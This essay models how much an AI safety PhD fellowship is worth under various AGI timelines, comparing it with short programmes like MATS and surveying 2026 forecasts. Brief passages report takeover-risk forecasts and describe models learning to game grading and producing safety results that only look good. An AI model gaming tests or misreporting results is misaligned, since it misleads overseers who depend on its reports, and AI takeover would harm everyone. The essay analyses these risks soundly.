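A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of a PhD fellow's research would come in time to reduce existential risk. The model has a deadline, after which further safety research by people no longer affects the outcome, for example because AI has escaped human control or because the problem has been solved.

Nobody knows when the deadline will fall. The model therefore uses the chance that it has not passed by year t:

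S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

Here m is the median wait in years. If m is 8, the chance is 50% after eight years and 25% after sixteen.

A researcher-year is what a fully trained safety researcher produces in a year. Suppose the fellow produces 0.2 researcher-years in the first year of the PhD, then 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 over the next four years, and 1.0 a year for the ten years after that. The total is 13 researcher-years if there is no deadline. These inputs and the three medians below are illustrative guesses.

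The expected output is the sum of each year's output multiplied by S at the middle of that year. With a median of three years, S(3.5) is 2^(−3.5/3), or about 0.45, so the fellow's 0.8 researcher-years in the fourth year count as 0.36.

| Year | Output with no deadline | Median 3 years | Median 8 years | Median 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
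| 3 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 6 to 15 | 10.0 | 1.23 | 4.34 | 7.11 |
| Total | 13.0 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Share produced during the fellowship | 23% | 55% | 35% | 27% |

Short timelines sharply reduce the value of the award, and most of what is left comes from the student years. Shortening the median timeline from 20 years to three removes 83% of the expected output after graduation but only 44% of the expected output before it. The chance that the deadline arrives while the fellow is still a student is 69% with a three-year median, compared with 16% with a 20-year median.

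The guess about student output therefore matters most when timelines are short. If students produced half as much as in the table, the total would fall by 28% with a three-year median and by 14% with a 20-year median. Career length matters most when timelines are long. Thirty years of research after the PhD, rather than ten, would nearly double the total to 18.4 researcher-years with a 20-year median, but would add only 5% with a three-year median.

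### Using a range of timelines

Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is closest to the three-year case, and Ord's median of 2038 falls between the other two. In July 2026 Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin.

A funder who thinks medians of three and 20 years are equally likely can average the two totals, which gives an expected output of about 6.3 researcher-years. The 20-year case contributes 78% of that, so even for a funder this unsure about timelines, a PhD award is mainly a bet that AI will arrive late.

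The formula makes very late arrivals too unlikely. With a three-year median, it gives a less than 1% chance that the deadline comes after 2050, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast gives at least 10%. They differ because the formula keeps the yearly risk constant, while most forecasters think the risk will fall if the next several years pass without transformative AI.

Ord did a similar calculation for writing a book, which he expects to take about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. In the model, work that pays off only after five years keeps 84% of its value with a 20-year median, 65% with an eight-year median and 31% with a three-year median. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they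 account for AI timelines. The best option is often several times better than the runner-up, so it can lose a lot of its value and still be the better choice.

### Students close to finishing, and postdocs

FLI also funds students partway through a PhD, and it has funded a few postdocs. They have less left to learn, so more of their work would come before an early deadline. The next table uses the same assumptions. The student with two years left produces 0.8 researcher-years in the first year and 1.0 in the second, then works for ten years. The postdoc works at the full rate for 13 years.

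| Expected researcher-years | Median 3 years | Median 8 years | Median 20 years | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD student | 2.7 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| PhD student with two years left | 3.9 | 7.3 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Postdoc | 4.1 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 13.0 |

With a three-year median, the student with two years left is expected to produce 42% more than the new student, for two fifths of the cost. This comparison overstates the value of late awards, because a student that far into a PhD would probably finish it without FLI's funding. The award could have a tiny effect if the student was already working on safety, or a large one if it brought them into the field.

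### A PhD or a three-month programme

Now suppose that an equally talented person takes a three-month training programme and starts full-time research as soon as it ends. They work at a constant fraction, q, of the PhD graduate's eventual rate. If both careers end after year 15, the short-programme graduate has 14.75 years of work with no deadline, and fewer expected years with one:

| Median wait | PhD fellow's output | Expected working years after the short programme | q needed to match the PhD |
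|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.73 | 3.95 | 0.69 |
| 8 years | 6.63 | 8.15 | 0.81 |
| 20 years | 9.80 | 11.45 | 0.86 |
| No deadline | 13.00 | 14.75 | 0.88 |

The last column is the second divided by the third. Someone who reaches 75% of the PhD graduate's rate would be the better investment if the median timeline is three years, but not if it is eight.

The threshold changes less than one might expect. Even with no deadline, the short-programme graduate needs a q of only 0.88, because they start much earlier. At a q of 0.7, they would have produced 3.3 researcher-years by the end of year five, compared with the PhD student's 3.0, but the PhD student would overtake them soon after the end of year six.

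Assuming a constant q also undervalues the short programme, since people learn at work. If its graduates started at 0.5 and improved as fast as PhD students do, they would be ahead under any timelines. The case for the PhD therefore depends on university training improving researchers more than the same years in a research job would. It might, because students have more freedom to fail and to study things no employer needs yet.

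The wait before starting adds to the short programme's lead. PhD applicants in FLI's last round waited at least nine months between the deadline and the start of the award. MATS, the mentoring programme, had a deadline of 7 June 2026 and a start date of 28 September, less than four months later. Counting both waits lowers the q needed from 0.69 to about 0.63 with a three-year median, but only from 0.86 to 0.84 with a 20-year median.

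### What the research costs

A PhD award costs FLI about $250,000 before tuition. Each additional fellow costs MATS $40,800, so the same money would pay for six places on its short programme. If someone else paid all six graduates to do research afterwards, each would need a q of only about 0.12 to 0.14 for the group to match one PhD fellow.

But that comparison leaves out salaries, and FLI's award already covers the student's living costs for five years. Suppose a full-time researcher costs $100,000 a year. Over the first five years, the two routes compare like this:

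| First five years, no deadline | PhD fellow | Short-programme graduate, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training award or place | $250,000 | $40,800 |
| Pay after training | $0 | $475,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $515,800 |
| Researcher-years | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Cost per researcher-year | $83,000 | $155,000 |

The PhD costs FLI less than the short programme unless FLI pays more than about $43,000 a year in tuition. A funder short of money might therefore prefer the PhD, even though the short programme produces slightly more research by the end of year five. That extra research would matter more to a funder with plenty of money and little time.

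Neither figure accounts for recipients who would have become safety researchers without the award. Suppose again that 60% of good applicants would become safety researchers without the award and 80% would with it. The award then adds a fifth of a career on average. That is about 1.3 researcher-years at around $190,000 each with an eight-year median, or about 0.55 researcher-years at more than $450,000 each with a three-year median. MATS's cost per researcher-year would rise in the same way if many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway.

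### What happened to people after short programmes

Nobody has measured q, but several surveys of MATS alumni show how many stay in the field and how soon they start. MATS had 527 alumni by 2026 and reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. About one in ten alumni has co-founded an active AI safety startup.

An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), reported that 78% of its 72 respondents were doing alignment work, but only 46% of alumni had replied. The share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. People still in AI safety are probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

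Three alumni told MATS that they were working on making AI more capable. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one of those two combined it with alignment work. Under FLI's view of AI companies, their output would count against the programme.

The model also assumes that research starts immediately. The best test of this is a MATS survey of scholars who continued into an extension of its programme in 2024. It found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three quarters had published results in some form, and 57% of those had work accepted by a conference. But these scholars had more than three months of training, and a third of them were doing independent research, which may depend on a series of short grants.

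In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 77% of respondents from the older cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 36% from the two newest, who had had less time to publish. Respondents most often credited the programme with improving their research skills (32 people) or strengthening their résumés (30). A stronger résumé can get someone into research sooner, which is valuable when time is short, but it does not raise their q once they are there.

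If a fifth of the short-programme graduates leave the field and every PhD fellow stays, the threshold for q rises to 0.86 with a three-year median and to just over 1 with an eight-year one, so the short programme would be the better choice only if timelines were short. If PhD fellows leave at the same rate, the thresholds return to 0.69 and 0.81. The records of FLI's fellows are too incomplete to tell which case is closer to the truth. At least three of the first eight PhD fellows left for safety jobs at companies, so they remained in the field.

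The short programme's alumni are also a selected group. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly 120 got offers. Many of those 120 could probably do useful research after three months of training, or even with none. A funder who replaced a PhD programme with many more short places would have to take weaker applicants, whose q might be lower. A person can also do both kinds of training. Treutlein took part in MATS just before his PhD, so his later work at Anthropic could count as a success for both programmes.

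The Buterin gift also paid for a short programme. The Future of Life Foundation, which FLI set up with part of the money, ran a 12-week fellowship in 2025 for people building AI tools that help humans reason and coordinate. It offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000, according to the foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. A PhD fellow takes seven to 15 months to receive that much from FLI. Participants worked on pilot projects from the start, so some could have had something useful to show by October. But 12 weeks is a short time, and most of the programme's value depends on how many continued their work afterwards.

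### Junior researchers are easier to find than senior ones

People who leave short programmes still need supervision. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that AI safety organisations lacked senior researchers to mentor junior ones. Many therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, even when they had money to hire more. Several wanted to watch candidates for longer, because a three-month project was often too short to show whether someone could do well without close supervision.

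This matters for q. Suppose a junior researcher works at 0.8 of the full rate but takes up 15% of a senior researcher's time. The net gain is 0.65, which is below the threshold even with a three-year median. PhD students also need supervision, but much of it comes from professors who would otherwise supervise someone else, not from the few senior people at safety organisations.

The number of junior researchers is also growing fast. AI safety research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while technical AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time staff in 2025. The staff figure leaves out many academics, so the real gap is smaller, but the organisations can hardly hire everyone. If an extra graduate of a short programme cannot find a job, q is zero however talented they are.

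A PhD programme could help with the shortage, but only slowly. A student who starts now might be ready to lead a team in the early 2030s. MATS has planned a residency of one or two years for senior researchers, which could add supervisors sooner because its participants already have experience.

### When a researcher-year is worth most

The analysis so far values a researcher-year equally whenever it comes before the deadline. A researcher-year may be worth more now, while few people work on AI safety. The field's technical organisations had roughly 300 staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, and staff numbers have grown by about 21% a year since 2010. The number of people working on governance and other non-technical subjects grew faster between 2022 and 2025, from about 100 to 500.

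Suppose an extra researcher-year is half as useful when the field is twice as big. With the field growing 21% a year, the value of a researcher-year halves every 3.6 years. In the model, this has the same effect as a deadline with a median of 3.6 years. Combined with a real deadline with a median of eight years, it acts like a single deadline with a median of 2.5 years, because 1/3.6 and 1/8 add to about 1/2.5. A PhD fellow's output is then worth about 2.2 of today's researcher-years, down from 6.6, and the q that a short-programme graduate needs falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

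This probably goes too far. If the growth continued for 15 years, the 600 staff would become more than 10,000. An experienced researcher could also be worth more in a larger field if it has many juniors and few seniors, because there would be more people to lead. But Ord agrees about the direction, since he expects AI safety to be less neglected later. He thinks that in some cases this is a stronger reason to work on it directly now than the risk that slower projects will come too late.

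The main reason to wait is that distant dangers are hard to see clearly, a problem Ord called nearsightedness in his 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem was more important, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

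Against this, Ord set four reasons to do some things early:

- Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, since less effort then goes in the wrong direction.
- Training and other lasting improvements pay off over more years.
- Efforts that grow, such as recruiting people who recruit others, have longer to compound. An early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred later ones.
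- Some research has to go through a long series of steps, each of which depends on the last. Ord called this serial depth and was least sure about it, because the examples he knew from business took only a couple of years.

He concluded that the field should first build general resources and do most of its specific research later. A PhD fellowship funds both. The student learns to do research, which is a lasting skill, and also writes papers on specific problems, which may turn out to be the wrong ones. This happened in FLI's 2015 round, which neglected deep learning.

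Ord's conclusion depends on his assumption that most of the risk from AI was decades away. If most of it is only eight years away, a five-year PhD leaves three years to use the training. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem if the dangerous systems will resemble those that researchers can already study. Ord's reasoning, which favoured training in 2014, therefore favours direct research when the risk is close.

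Even if Ord's factor of ten is right, it reduces the value of a PhD award only modestly. It applies when the danger is far away, which is also when most of the fellow's output comes after graduation. With a 20-year median timeline, cutting the value of the student years by nine tenths lowers the total from 9.8 researcher-years to 7.4. Ord also allowed for some early specialist work, because it can show whether a risk is credible and give a new field enough academic standing to attract other researchers. FLI's first fellows may have helped in both ways.

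### How fast a funder should spend

A funder must also decide how much to spend now and how much to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder trying to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder splits its money between research, influence over the people building AGI, and savings, which earn a return.

In the best-guess version of the model, the stock of research changes each year by x^0.3 − 0.03R, where x is that year's spending on research and R is the existing stock. The exponent gives strong diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research. The second term means 3% of existing research becomes useless every year. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it.

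In Cook and Corlouer's model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work does little at first, then a lot, then little again. Cook and Corlouer weighted the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, and used a computer to search for the spending plan with the best overall result.

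The best plan usually spent between 5% and 35% of the funder's money each year in the 2020s. AI safety funders were estimated to be spending at most 3% at the time. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best rate was about 25% if safety was easy to achieve and 35% if it was hard. With a median of 2050 and hard safety, it was under 10%. When safety is hard and AGI is far off, a funder does better to let its money grow until it can afford to spend at the level where more spending raises the chance of success fastest.

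The high rates depend heavily on the assumption that money left over after AGI has no value, which gives a funder reason to spend everything before then. Diminishing returns favor slower spending, since spreading the money over several years produces more research per dollar. Most of the model's 40 or so inputs are guesses. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

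The best rate of spending also depends on the size of the starting fund. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion, based partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. With a tenth of the money, the best plan was to spend more slowly.

FLI already spends at roughly the pace Cook and Corlouer recommended for short timelines. The money it drew from its endowment in 2025 was about 26% of what Lightcone recently appeared to hold. But in Cook and Corlouer's model, money spent on research adds to the stock of research in the same year, which fits a grant to an experienced team much better than a new student's stipend. Their case for spending more under short timelines therefore supports research that is ready soon, and would not justify more PhD awards unless the students were productive early.

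Someone who expects AGI soon could still have reason to plan for the chance that it comes late, if little can be done in the next few years but much could be done in the next few decades. In the model, such a bet was only occasionally right. It required a low yearly chance that some other catastrophe would make the work pointless, and influence that either stayed affordable or didn't matter much. A funder with short timelines who pays for new PhD students is making a similar but less extreme bet, because the students also do some research early.

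Funders do less good when they are wrong about timelines in either direction. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared funders who were nearly certain of the wrong timelines with funders who had corrected their views and changed their spending. He found a gain of 40% from switching from medium to short timelines, and of 20% from switching the other way. With his inputs, expecting AI too late was therefore worse than expecting it too early.

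### Research that doesn't come in equal units

Counting researcher-years treats four one-year projects as equal to one four-year project, but a hard theoretical problem may yield nothing until the end. With a three-year median timeline, a four-year project that pays off only on completion keeps 40% of its value, while four years of work that is useful throughout keeps 65%. With a 20-year median, the figures are 87% and 93%. Short timelines therefore most reduce the value of research that pays off only at the end, which is the kind a PhD best protects from an employer's demands.

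A few results may also matter far more than the rest. Suppose a breakthrough would be worth 500 researcher-years, and a PhD raises a person's chance of making it before the deadline from 1% to 2%. That increase alone would add five researcher-years in expectation, nearly as much as the whole award is worth with an eight-year median. Nobody knows whether a PhD has such an effect. Even if it does, FLI has only 17 PhD fellows and could easily see no breakthrough.

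Teaching makes timelines matter more. If a fellow graduates and takes on a PhD student six years after the award began, that student starts where the fellow did, but with six fewer years before the deadline. The student adds 0.7 expected researcher-years with a three-year median timeline, 3.9 with an eight-year one and 8.0 with a 20-year one. Two such students would together add half as much as the fellow in the first case and more than the fellow in the last. Some of these students would have become safety researchers anyway, so the real gain is smaller. Alumni of short programmes can also teach, and can start years earlier.

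A US-China governance fellow might help the two countries agree to slow down AI development, which would give every other researcher more time. With an eight-year median, a one-year delay before any of the fellow's work was due would raise the value of that work by 9%, and would do the same for everyone else starting then. Cook and Corlouer left this out of their model as well. They expected that funders could do little to delay AGI if it came early, but thought this was less likely to be true if it came late.

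The last year before the deadline could be worth more than earlier years, because researchers would be testing the systems that matter. Cook and Corlouer found that a clear warning shortly before AGI improved the outcome by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in the last six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% in the last year. Last-minute money is useful only if there are people who can do the work. A second-year PhD student could help but probably not lead, and a student who had not yet started would be too late to help.

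## Whether to train researchers when AI may arrive within years

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it funds researchers early because AI safety research "may take decades" to complete. This passage is still on its fellowships page, next to the claim that the way to a safer future with AI is "not to impede the development of this new technology". FLI no longer holds that view and has campaigned for a pause in AI development since early 2023. It probably wrote the passage before then and never revised it, so the passage is weak evidence of what FLI believes now.

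In a February 2025 podcast episode, Aguirre told the host, Daniel Filan, that AGI had been "clearly decades away" when he and Tegmark founded FLI, but that he now saw AI as the danger approaching fastest. He gave no date of his own, but he said it made quite a big difference to people in AI safety whether forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site he started, expected AGI in 2030 or 2035. In a 2026 conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tegmark said that most of the serious technical people he knew had stopped talking about decades.

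Aguirre wants to slow AI down to allow time for the research. He wants companies to pause AGI development now and to build superintelligence only if they can give very strong guarantees that it is safe, which he is not sure anyone ever could. If governments adopted this policy, researchers could spend decades on safety, and a student who started a PhD today would finish in plenty of time.

FLI's campaign and its fellowships therefore support each other, because a fellow's training is worth more the longer AI takes to arrive. For the same reason, the fellowships are poor insurance against the campaign failing. If companies keep racing, FLI loses both the political argument and much of the value of its new PhD awards.

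### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026, mainly because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

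The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

The *AI 2027* team found the result convincing. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo is a co-author, so the 2030 median that Ord reproduced is out of date.

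Paul Christiano, who led one of FLI's 2015 projects and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and that one person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military.

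In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview published a week later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the three-year risk of takeover near 50% if companies took no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

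Others expect AGI to take longer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that it was still five to ten years away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, gives the longest of the recent estimates. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the desk work in every profession better than a 90th-percentile professional, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. These figures imply overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

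| Who | When in 2026 | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November | Superintelligence, if companies do not slow down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI preferable to the best human AI researchers, without a slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
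| Ord | July | AI that changes civilisation | Probably a decade away |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | A majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Differing definitions explain some of the gap. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its own data centre years before a panel of experts agreed that affordable AI could outdo good lawyers, accountants and managers at their jobs. The experts also answered six months before METR published its assessment.

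### How much the forecasts have moved

The experts' short-term forecasts were too cautious. Their median prediction was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Over the past 18 months, forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated AI even more than AI experts did, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and they did so only slightly.

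The forecasters with short timelines have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The team's timelines hardly changed in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later, they inferred a speed-up from METR's figures that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance.

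A student who started a PhD in autumn 2025 has seen all of these revisions and, at the American median pace, has more than four years left. The forecasts will probably change again before the student graduates, and some could move to later dates.

### The case against starting a PhD now

For anyone who accepts the *AI 2027* team's latest forecast, new PhD awards come too late. If FLI reopened applications in autumn 2027, its next fellows would start in autumn 2028, when AI would probably already be doing the research they hoped to learn. In the timing model, a new PhD student's expected output is about 0.55 researcher-years if the median wait is one year, a fifth of the figure for a three-year median.

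The argument against training new researchers is weakest where it assumes that powerful AI sets a deadline for their work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between the date when AI takes over AI research and the point of no return, after which people can no longer change what happens. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects AI's takeover of research to lead quickly to much stronger AI, because each system could help to build the next. But companies could hold back their best systems, or governments could force them to. A student who began in 2028 might then still have useful years ahead, though probably in a very different kind of research.

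Some of the advice against a PhD does not depend on such extreme forecasts. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay for people who want to do good through their careers, points out that a PhD takes three to seven years and recommends direct work for anyone who mainly wants skills or credibility. It argues that machine learning and AI safety employers care more about good work than degrees. A company or nonprofit may provide more supervision than a professor with many students on unrelated topics, though having a great mentor matters more than the choice between them.

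This is good advice for someone with a job offer. But MATS found that many safety organisations hire only people who need little supervision, so direct work may not be available. Among researchers who expect AI to arrive soon, those without a job are no better off than PhD students, and they have less money.

A long project can also become obsolete. The cryptographer's blog post *Do You Really Need a Cryptography PhD in the AI Era?* (2026) warns that a topic that looked important at enrolment may be irrelevant or already solved by graduation. Its example is zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. That field had changed almost beyond recognition since 2022, and AI safety moves at least as fast. But a PhD student can change topics, as Anwar did during a Buterin Fellowship.

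### Experienced people and faster policy work

The shortage of senior safety researchers is a reason to train more people only if there is time to train them. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI, argued in 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do a PhD because the alternatives were usually much worse at producing people who can lead research. Someone who started a PhD in autumn 2024 and took the median American time would graduate in mid-2030. If the shortage has to end by 2028, a funder must find people who are already experienced, for instance by paying professors in nearby fields to switch.

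Students also take up the time of supervisors, who are scarce. An hour Steinhardt spends teaching a first-year student, for example, is an hour not spent on Transluce's tools for understanding AI. Less time is lost if the supervisor would have taught somebody anyway, and a good student soon starts to save the supervisor time. But if AI arrives in one or two years, the student might never save as much time as the teaching took.

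Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer political action. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expected superintelligence built with methods like today's to cause human extinction, and argued that governments could prevent this by acting aggressively enough. A law can bind every company at once, including those that would ignore a safety paper.

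But nobody has shown that policy work is reliably faster than research. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Both are signs of political support, but neither is a binding limit. Large campaigns can also backfire, as Buterin warned FLI.

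The METR assessment suggests that policy and research are only partly competing options. It took 11 weeks of technical work and did more than anything else to convince Lifland and colleagues that companies urgently need to pause or slow down. METR began as the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which FLI funded in 2023, though FLI can claim only a small share of the credit. Experienced researchers produced evidence that policymakers could use within months, which a group of first-year students could not have done.

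Ending the fellowships would also do little for policy work. They probably cost under 5% of FLI's spending, and FLI can afford to expand its campaigns without closing them. The stronger argument for redirecting people into policy is that some of the students might be excellent policy researchers, though others would make poor lobbyists and good mathematicians.

### The case for training people anyway

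PhD students can be useful before they graduate. Some of the first Buterin Fellows published important work within about a year. If timelines are short, a funder should care more about what an applicant could produce in the first year than about what kind of professor they might become.

The uncertainty in the forecasts also favours some training. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, an essay that predates the 2026 forecasts, argues that a person's fit with a particular PhD could easily matter more than the median date for AI. That reasoning is strong when AI might come in five years or in 30. But the essay also says that a PhD looks worse under very short timelines, partly because AI would then probably come from methods like today's and academics find it hard to work on the leading models. For people who agree with Christiano, very short timelines are now the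 main case.

Mowshowitz thinks there is slightly less than a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should the critical events come later. A single student can rarely avoid both problems, but a funder can by paying mostly for work that will be useful next year and keeping a few students in training in case AI arrives later.

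#### A slowdown would give students more time

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano told Patel that fixing security would take at least months, possibly six to 12, and admitted that few people shared his view. A pause of that length would let a current student finish another paper, but a new student would need longer to qualify.

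Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which could last much longer. Even a small chance of a long pause raises the expected output of a new fellow. If a funder whose median wait is one year also thinks there is a 20% chance of a pause that outlasts the 15 years of work in the timing model, the expected output rises from 0.55 researcher-years to about 3.0. About 86% of that total comes from the case in which the pause happens.

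A long pause would also increase the need for safety researchers, since its purpose would be to solve problems that nobody had solved in time, and somebody would have to work out when it was safe to continue. FLI's governance fellows study the related problem of how to make an agreement between the United States and China hold.

#### Independence and the freedom to leave

University researchers can criticise AI companies without asking their permission. METR had to let Anthropic remove confidential information from its assessment in exchange for access, and Christiano had to stress that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. A PhD student has no such agreement but usually sees much less of the companies' internal work. Independence therefore helps most in research that needs only published models, such as testing whether the models' safeguards work.

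Jenner and Treutlein took jobs at AI companies long before a five-year award would have run out, and other students could do the same if forecasters come to expect advanced AI sooner. A student who leaves early gives up the degree, which an academic career requires, but keeps the skills and the papers.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 essay for people who had finished a short programme such as MATS without a clear plan, makes a similar case for applying. It argues that a PhD is often better than doing research alone and is a good place to develop a plan while the job market is so competitive. Applicants have nearly a year between applying and starting, so they can wait for more news about AI and still turn the place down. The same reasoning supports applying in late 2026, though the student would need a funder other than FLI.

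### AI systems that do research

Even if AI causes no catastrophe, a student may graduate into a field where AI does much of the research. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. One reason Christiano gave for his shorter timelines was that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

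AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on its Anthropic assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be working for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the calculation:

- Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
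- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments does not change, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed by now is probably higher still, at around ten times.

Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the calculated figure. But the calculation depends on a simple model of research, and Cotra thinks the true figure could be much higher or lower.

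Thomas Kwa, also at METR, is more sceptical about what faster coding can do. If researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding would only double their output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Cotra's tenfold speed-up can be right only if the work that AI does not speed up originally took at most a tenth of researchers' time, so AI would already have to be helping with much of the reading and thinking.

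#### When the research is about safety

Safety research is harder to hand over to AI than mathematics, because safety questions usually have no definite answer that a computer can check. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about safety research.

Models may also learn to produce research that only looks good. Training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading, as Field reported from the Hinton Lectures.

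A false success could be especially dangerous in safety research. If a model reports that a method has made another AI system honest, the researcher needs to know whether the method works or only helps the system pass the test. A company that relied on a mistaken report could release a dangerous system.

### Which skills gain value

AI will probably reduce the value of writing routine experiment code, searching the literature and solving problems that others have stated precisely. Choosing problems and judging evidence will become more valuable as long as people are still better than AI at them. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and five for choosing the question and checking the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks. Doubling the coding speed again would raise the researcher's output by only 5%, while saving one week on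 choosing and checking would raise it by 22%.

One reader of Kwa's analysis described this happening in product development. AI let the reader's team test more ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

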